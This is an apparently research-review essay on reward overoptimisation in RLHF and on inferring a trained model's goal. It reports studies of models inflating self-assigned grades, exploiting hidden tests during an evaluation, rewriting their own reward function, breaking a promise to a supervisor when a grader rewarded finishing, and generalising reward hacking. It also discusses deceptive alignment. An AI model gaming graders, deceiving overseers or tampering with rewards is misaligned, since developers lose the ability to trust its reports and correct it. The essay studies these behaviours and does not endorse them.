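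This counts heavily against the two-agent reading as a general explanation. Even if the policy's probabilities count as an implicit reward model, and so as an evaluator, no part of the system can exploit another, because the scores are a function of the policy itself and training never searches for responses that score highly. It only adjusts the probabilities to fit the recorded choices.

The paper's results on length suggest another source for the errors. Smaller models, and models restricted to a small KL divergence, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as response length. But correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only misleading feature. The win rates are also a less certain standard than the gold scores in a synthetic experiment, because GPT-4 is a stand-in for human judgement and has its own biases.

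### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model of selection. In this model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference policy chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards. The rule describes how much average reward a trained policy can gain from $M$ recorded comparisons if it moves at most a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference policy.

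One limit comes from $K$. A standard inequality from information theory implies that for every positive number $t$, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the winner among roughly $2pM$ candidates, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Together the limits give

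$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy reaches this limit up to a constant factor. They advise letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Adding more data therefore raises the data limit only slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it from about 4.7 to about 5.2 standard deviations, a gain of about 10%.

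The experiments follow the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model supplied the preferences, and the proxies were Qwen models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A separate Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the experimenters formed up to 300,000 pairs from them. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, a better fit than the alternatives they tried. It held for all three proxy sizes, with and without noise in the preferences, and for both best-of-*n* and a method that shifts the reference policy's probabilities towards higher-scoring responses.

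The upper limit applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, with or without a separate reward model. The formula doesn't include the number of networks or agents. But the derivation assumes that whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the rewards. Refitting breaks this assumption, because earlier judgements have shaped the policy that writes the new responses. Under this theory, a reward model that keeps adapting could therefore still do better than a frozen one.

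### Refitted, jointly trained and combined reward models

The evidence on refitting somewhat favours the one-agent prediction. In Wolf and colleagues' controlled benchmark, overoptimisation decreased from round to round. If the policy had kept finding new weaknesses, overoptimisation would have stayed level or risen.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under certain conditions, when designers use feedback to correct a reward function, the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy. This rules out hacking in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*, but the guarantee is modest. In the three-response example, the reference policy has an average value of about 0.6, so a repaired reward that led to a policy with only that value would meet the guarantee, even though response 2 is worth 0.7.

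Gauthier and colleagues made the policy take account of how the reward model will respond to it, the remedy that follows most directly from the two-agent reading. Their version that works without access to the true preferences won 55% of the decided comparisons against standard training. If the two methods were equally good, a margin at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The margin is too small to show that modelling the reward model as a second player helps in practice.

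Cooper, which updates the policy and reward model in the same step, had a much larger effect, since it avoided the collapse in accuracy that came with a frozen reward model. Most of the benefit seems to come from reference answers, because training directly on a program that checks them did almost as well. A two-agent account would instead credit the reward model's ability to keep pace with the policy. A reward model that learns only from its own scores has no reference answers to correct it.

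Training an evaluator directly against the policy's attempts to fool it, as in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, also depends on an outside source of correction. The policy can supply suspicious responses, but something else has to establish which are bad. Given such a source, the method is an efficient way to choose what to label, because it looks for responses whose scores are likely to be wrong.

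Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, test Turner's warning about adding graders. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and other cautious adjustments reduced the harm from overoptimisation. In a related case, Fujimoto and colleagues used the lower of two critics' predictions, which raised returns on most of the simulated robots.

Suppose a designer takes the lowest score from three reward models, and each overrates a random 10% of bad responses. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only 0.1% of bad responses. A search through ten bad responses has about a 1% chance of including one that all three overrate, while a search through a million will find about a thousand. The ensemble lets the designer optimise further before finding such responses, but enough optimisation will still find them. If all three models learned from raters who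 were swayed by confident wording, their errors won't be independent, and the lowest score may be hardly safer than the score from any single model.

### Does the number of agents explain anything further?

If the reward model is frozen, the number of agents implies nothing about overoptimisation. The earlier counts for this case were two agents for PPO and one for GRPO. Best-of-*n* sampling with two frozen networks has none, because nothing in it learns. The reward model and its errors can be the same in all three cases, and Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation with both PPO and best-of-*n*. The second agent in the PPO run is the critic, but the errors are in the reward model.

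The inequality behind the limit of Aouad and colleagues also restricts what a clever opponent could achieve. Apply it to the reward model's error instead of the true reward. If the errors average zero on the reference policy's responses and are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, then the average error on the responses of any policy within a KL divergence of $K$ is at most

$$\tau\sqrt{2K}$$

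With $\tau = 0.2$ and $K = 2$, no policy can inflate its average score by more than 0.4, however accurately it represents the reward model. A more capable policy may get closer to this limit, but the limit depends only on the size of the errors and the amount of optimisation.

The result depends on the assumption about the errors. In the three-response example, $\tau$ is about 0.09, and writing response 3 every time requires a KL divergence of about 4.6. After allowing for the average error of −0.04, the formula gives a limit of about 0.23, but the actual error is 0.7. One rare and badly misjudged response is enough to exceed the limit. Engineers can't easily rule out such responses by checking typical ones, and this is the strongest remaining part of Turner's argument.

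On the one-agent reading, the remedies are to collect more comparisons, stay closer to the reference policy, and stop before the peak. The experiments support all three for frozen reward models, though a KL penalty did no better than stopping early. On the two-agent reading, the remedy is to strengthen the evaluator faster than the policy or, following Turner, to avoid building agents that aim at ratings. The experiments provide little evidence about Turner's proposal, because none of them compares a policy that aims at high ratings with one that aims at good results.

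When the reward model learns during training, it helps to describe the policy and reward model as two adaptive components. In the earlier example where a single number set two scores, refitting pushed the policy to response 1 although people preferred response 2. To predict that outcome, an analyst would have needed to know how the reward model would change in response to the policy, as well as the size of the initial error and the amount of optimisation. The same is true of a policy that learns to influence its future reward model, since the error it exploits doesn't exist when training begins. But the number of adaptive components is still a poor guide to overoptimisation. Cooper and a system whose reward model learns only from its own scores both have two adapting networks, but only Cooper receives outside information about which responses are right.

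An experiment could test whether a policy's information about its evaluator affects overoptimisation, in addition to proxy error and distance from the reference policy. It would train two copies of a policy against the same frozen reward model and give one copy information about some of the reward model's known errors. A larger gap between proxy and gold scores for the informed copy, at the same KL divergence, would be evidence of such an effect. The closest existing test is the comparison of policy sizes by Gao and colleagues, which found almost no difference, but a larger policy doesn't necessarily have more information about its evaluator.

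## What goal to assign to an RLHF-trained system

Overoptimisation shows what training selects for, but not what the finished policy is trying to do, if anything. In the three-response example, training against the frozen reward model produces a policy that writes response 3, which has the highest score and the lowest human value. That behaviour is equally consistent with several different goals and with having no goal.

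### Four explanations of one response

The policy may aim at the reward model's score. Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns the policy that score as its utility during training, both when the reward model is frozen and the policy is the only agent, and when engineers refit the reward model and there are two agents.

Another possibility is that the policy aims at human approval and writes response 3 because it mistakenly believes people like it. If the reward model were accurate and regularly refitted, we could merge it with the policy into a single agent whose goal is human approval. The reward model here is frozen and inaccurate, so we can't merge them this way. The trained network could still have this goal, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about what people like before engineers fit any reward model.

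The policy may also have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores, such as sounding confident. The training diagram has no variable for this goal, so counting the agents in training, whether as one or two, gives no reason to assign it. Assigning it would mean claiming that the trained network is one agent by itself, with a utility that nobody wrote down.

The policy may instead write response 3 out of habit. This fits a count of zero agents, which the procedure usually gives for a frozen policy.

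We have to change something to tell these explanations apart. Suppose response 3 is the most confidently worded of the three, and the policy believes what we tell it.

| What we tell the policy | If it aims at the score | If it aims at approval | If it aims to sound confident | If it has no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model now scores response 1 highest | Switches to 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
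| People like response 2 best | Stays | Switches to 2 | Stays | Stays |
| An editor will reverse the tone of every response before anyone reads or scores it | Picks what will score best after editing | Picks what people will like best after editing | Switches to a hedged response | Stays |

Only the news about the editor distinguishes a goal of sounding confident from a habit of doing so, because it changes the effect of confident writing. The table also depends on each piece of news changing only one belief. But a policy that aims at approval might take a new scoring rule as evidence of what people like, and switch to response 1 too.

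### Is reward the policy's target?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training on reward doesn't usually produce a policy that wants reward. He was writing about methods such as PPO, in which reward affects the policy only through the training update. In one example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to want to press the button, since thoughts about the button produced none of its earlier rewards. A robot that wants rubbish in bins even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and neglect the rubbish.

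Turner disputes the common view that selecting for high reward must produce a policy that pursues reward, arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the policy is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few people make fitness their aim. The theorems behind reinforcement learning don't settle the matter either, because they guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy only if the learner keeps trying every action, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

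Critics mostly attacked the scope of Turner's claim. One thought that he had put a sound point far too strongly and that fewer researchers had made the mistake than he supposed. Another objected that "the" optimisation target is ambiguous, because the learning algorithm and the policy it produces can have different targets. A third pointed out that reward is the target for an agent that plans by searching for high reward. The harshest critic held that the argument covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of learners, and that language models exploit flaws in their rewards because they optimise reward.

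Much of this dispute comes from ambiguity about whether "system" means the training algorithm or the policy. Changing the reward makes the training process produce a different policy, so that process has reward as its goal. We need separate evidence to assign a goal to the frozen policy. An online essay, *Two notions of a goal*, adds that the two kinds of optimisation are separate only if training stops. Learners like us keep acquiring new targets from feedback while acting on the ones they already have.

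Turner has since withdrawn his argument that a policy has no thoughts about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen them. A pretrained language model already has the concept of reward, and its training data may have included claims that clever AI systems seek it. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. His demanding standard for reward optimisation requires a system to choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also to interfere with the reward signal itself.

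By that standard, a model that hard-codes the answers to a set of software tests isn't a reward optimiser, since it has only found an unintended way to satisfy the tests. Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic led a model by small steps towards rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a general tendency to tamper, but weaker evidence against the model having the score as its goal, because a model can pursue high scores without changing how they are computed.

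### Objectives that nobody specified

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more general possibility, that training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training shapes that objective only through behaviour, so the network can end up with any objective that leads to good behaviour on the training tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a video game, in which the designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin but it learned to run to the right through the level.

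A model with a learned objective can also behave as if it had one of the other candidate goals. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, where a model pursues a high score for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, where it pursues the score as a means to something else. For example, a model might seek high scores so that engineers have no reason to modify it. As long as the engineers keep scoring it and acting on the scores, it behaves like a model that pursues high scores for their own sake. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly in training and very differently after release.

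The procedure for discovering agents could reveal such an objective only if the analyst included it among the variables. If the analyst leaves out the confidence of the wording, the procedure may instead label one of that variable's causes as a utility, as it did with the thermometer.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't fix the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much this inference can establish under three models of how a goal leads to behaviour. In the simplest, the agent always acts optimally. In the other two, its choices are partly random. One of these makes better actions more probable, and the other has the agent trade reward off against variety.

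For the two models with random choices, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by a combination of two changes. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi$ to each state and adds the discounted difference to each step's reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting state. The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's expected reward:

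$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big(R'(s,a,s')\big) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big(R(s,a,s')\big)$$

In the one-step task used earlier, this second change can hide a difference in goals. Action 1 is the better choice in that task because it usually leads to state 1, where rewards are more common. A different reward function could give 0.24 for taking action 0 and 0.73 for taking action 1, whatever state follows. An agent with the first reward function aims to reach state 1, while an agent with the second aims only to take action 1. Both behave identically however long we watch. But if we swap the two actions' state probabilities, the first agent switches to action 0 and the second keeps taking action 1.

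The ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes. Under either model with random choices, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. If the agent acts optimally, the reward functions that fit have the same best policies but can rank the others differently.

The guarantee disappears once the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the transition probabilities differ at all from those under which the agent was observed, then for any observed policy there are two reward functions that both fit it but are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment. The same holds if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next. Even a tiny change in the transition probabilities is enough. Suppose the reward after action 1 is −99.27 in state 1 and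 900.73 in state 0. When state 1 has its original probability of 0.9, the expected reward is 0.73. At 0.901 it drops to −0.27, and action 0 becomes the better choice.

An analyst who prefers simple explanations would reject such a reward function, and nobody would propose it as a real system's goal. But simplicity can't settle every case, because liking action 1 is no more complicated than wanting state 1. The goal an analyst infers also depends on how they assume goals and behaviour are linked. Skalse and Abate show that if the analyst assumes optimal behaviour, any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong goal. If the analyst assumes that better actions are more probable, they can misjudge the amount of randomness and still recover the right ranking of policies.

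They cite earlier work showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also combines several rounds of evidence, but about a language model. Its method keeps a probability distribution over possible objectives, narrows it with each round, and flags unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred objective is unreliable. The researchers applied it to a model trained to be less toxic, then used the inferred reward in RLHF, which reduced toxicity about as much as the original method. So the inferred reward is a usable training signal, but as the one-step task shows, a reward that leads to the same behaviour could still differ from the model's own objective.

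### Measuring goal-directedness

Even if the goal is uncertain, we can ask how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision, they start with a proposed utility $U$ and predict that the system chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

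$$\pi_k(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(k\,\mathbb{E}(U \mid d, s)\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(k\,\mathbb{E}(U \mid d', s)\big)}$$

The number $k$ stands for competence. At $k = 0$ the choice is random, and as $k$ grows the system picks the best option more and more reliably. MEG is the advantage that the best version of this prediction has over a random guess among the $n$ options:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left( \log \pi_k(D \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n} \right)$$

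Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and heads towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Setting $k = \log 2$ predicts the 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that chose at random would have a MEG of 0. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because $k$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to MEG when $k$ is negative if one wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

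The earlier policy, which learned from the flawed scores, writes response 3 about 94% of the time. With the score as its utility, its MEG is about 0.82, out of a possible 1.10. With human value as its utility, its MEG is about 0.77, but the best $k$ is negative, so the policy looks like one that tries to write what people like least. The score is therefore a better explanation of the policy than human value, unless the policy is mistaken about what people like.

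MEG can't separate the score from every rival, though, because it doesn't change if we rescale the utility. If the confidence of the three responses were 5, 6 and 9 out of 10, sounding confident would also get exactly 0.82. MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they widened the goal region, the optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well by luck. A narrower utility still predicted the policy well, since the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A policy that is optimal for its training reward can therefore look more strongly directed at something narrower than at that reward.

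MacDermott and colleagues also warn that MEG depends on which variables the analyst considers. Every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG for some utility defined over its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. They suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish true goals from ones that fit the behaviour by coincidence.

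Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask a different question: how fully does a model use its abilities for a goal that somebody gives it? If $R_\pi$ is the model's return on a task, their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}(R_\pi) - \mathbb{E}(R_{\text{random}})}{\mathbb{E}(R_{\text{full}}) - \mathbb{E}(R_{\text{random}})}$$

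where $R_{\text{full}}$ is the return it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm, the result is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, such as measuring a single block, and used simulations to predict how well it could do on four larger tasks. One was to build the tall tower using noisy measurements. Another was to split blocks of known heights into two towers as equal as possible. In the third, the model had to build the equal towers itself, while the environment changed 20% of its actions at random and sometimes inserted distracting text. The fourth combined all of these, so the model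 had to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then took one per block and built a poor tower. The length of the text didn't explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below its abilities.

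The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable trait. But it only covers the goal in the prompt, so it can't show that the weaker models lacked goals. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may also have trained the models to keep answers short or to finish on time, and taking one measurement per block would serve those aims. The results also predate today's reasoning models. The team tried some early ones, but these models often made up the environment's replies.

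### Evidence that models pursue scores

The simplest case for a score-seeking goal is a model that grades itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the model writes a response and a grade between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward. Wireheading means getting reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the task. An honest model grades an imperfect answer below 1, so a model that always writes 1 gets more reward. The paper predicts inflated grades and finds them. Inflation alone doesn't show that the model is seeking reward, because a habit of writing 1 would look the same.

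Researchers have therefore looked at what models write when they reason. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a user claims to be one of the assistant's graders before making a request. A second language model reads the assistant's private reasoning and separately records whether the assistant mentions the claim, whether it gives the grader or the score as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Treating the score as a reason is the best evidence of a score-seeking goal, since an assistant can mention a grader and still ignore what the grader wants.

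Even a reason the model states explicitly is hard to interpret. Turner points out that "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well", an echo of text about AI systems, or part of a plan to achieve something else. A model may also take account of its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

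A model's behaviour can also be evidence. Højmark and colleagues describe a pre-release test by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether score-seeking generalises. They taught a model about the biases of reward models, trained it to exploit some of those biases, and found that it also exploited ones it had not been trained to exploit. Separate habits would not explain that. But they built the model for this purpose, so the result shows that training can produce a goal of scoring well, not how often it does.

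Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training suggests that an analyst can't identify a model's learned goal from the reward function alone. As Højmark and colleagues summarise this and related work, training on obvious cheating made models misbehave on unrelated prompts too, but less so when the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable. The same rewarded behaviour therefore seems to lead to different conduct elsewhere, depending on how the training prompt described it.

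### Changing the scorer and telling the model

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, run the most direct test of whether the score is a model's goal. They change what the model believes its grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the change in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style instead of the grader's. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and papers that describe what the grader rewards. These documents never describe how AI models behave, because the model might imitate that behaviour.

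Early trials ran into the problem of one belief changing another. A model that learned of one authority's preference often concluded that the others shared it. The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents describe a grader $G$ that wants some feature $f$ and another authority $D$ that wants the opposite. In the second copy the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the rate at which a model produces the feature, the gap is

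$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other evaluations, it was wrong about the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, so the training may not have been strong enough to change it.

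They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. This was not simply because the later checkpoints responded more to documents in general. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main coding evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

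Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
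| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint follows the grader. A model with a fixed habit would break the promise at the same rate in both columns, and one that followed its developers would break it more often in the second column. The late checkpoint also broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before any of this fine-tuning, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

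Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the same tendency to favour the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The model chose between two ways of writing lists. When the two authorities' preferences were swapped, its choice shifted by 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Neither way of writing lists is a form of cheating, so a narrow trick for passing tests would not produce this effect.

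These results are the best evidence so far for assigning the score as a goal, but they concern coding models, and the grader in the documents is an automatic code grader, so they don't show that a chat model trained with RLHF pursues its reward model's score. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking may depend on the context, and that a chat model may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation. None of these models has met Turner's standard either, because following a grader's preferences doesn't require interfering with the reward signal.

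The same design would work for a chat model. An experimenter could teach one copy that its reward model scores long answers higher while people prefer short ones, and teach another copy the reverse. If the length of the answers follows what each copy was taught about the reward model, the score is the better candidate for the goal. If it follows what each was taught about people, their approval is the better candidate. If the length doesn't change, the experimenter should first check that the model remembers the training documents when it answers, because Højmark and colleagues found that it sometimes didn't. If it does, it may have a third objective or only a habit, and the experimenter would then have to change the effects of its answers, as with the editor who reverses the tone.

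A model that follows the scorer may value the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these cases, but the checks for terminal edges suggest a way to do so. The experimenter could teach two more copies the same opposing preferences, and also teach them that nobody will use the scores to train the model or to decide whether to release it. If the answers still follow the reward model, the model values the score for its own sake. If they stop following it, the score was a means, and the experimenter would have to look for the goal among the things the score used to affect.
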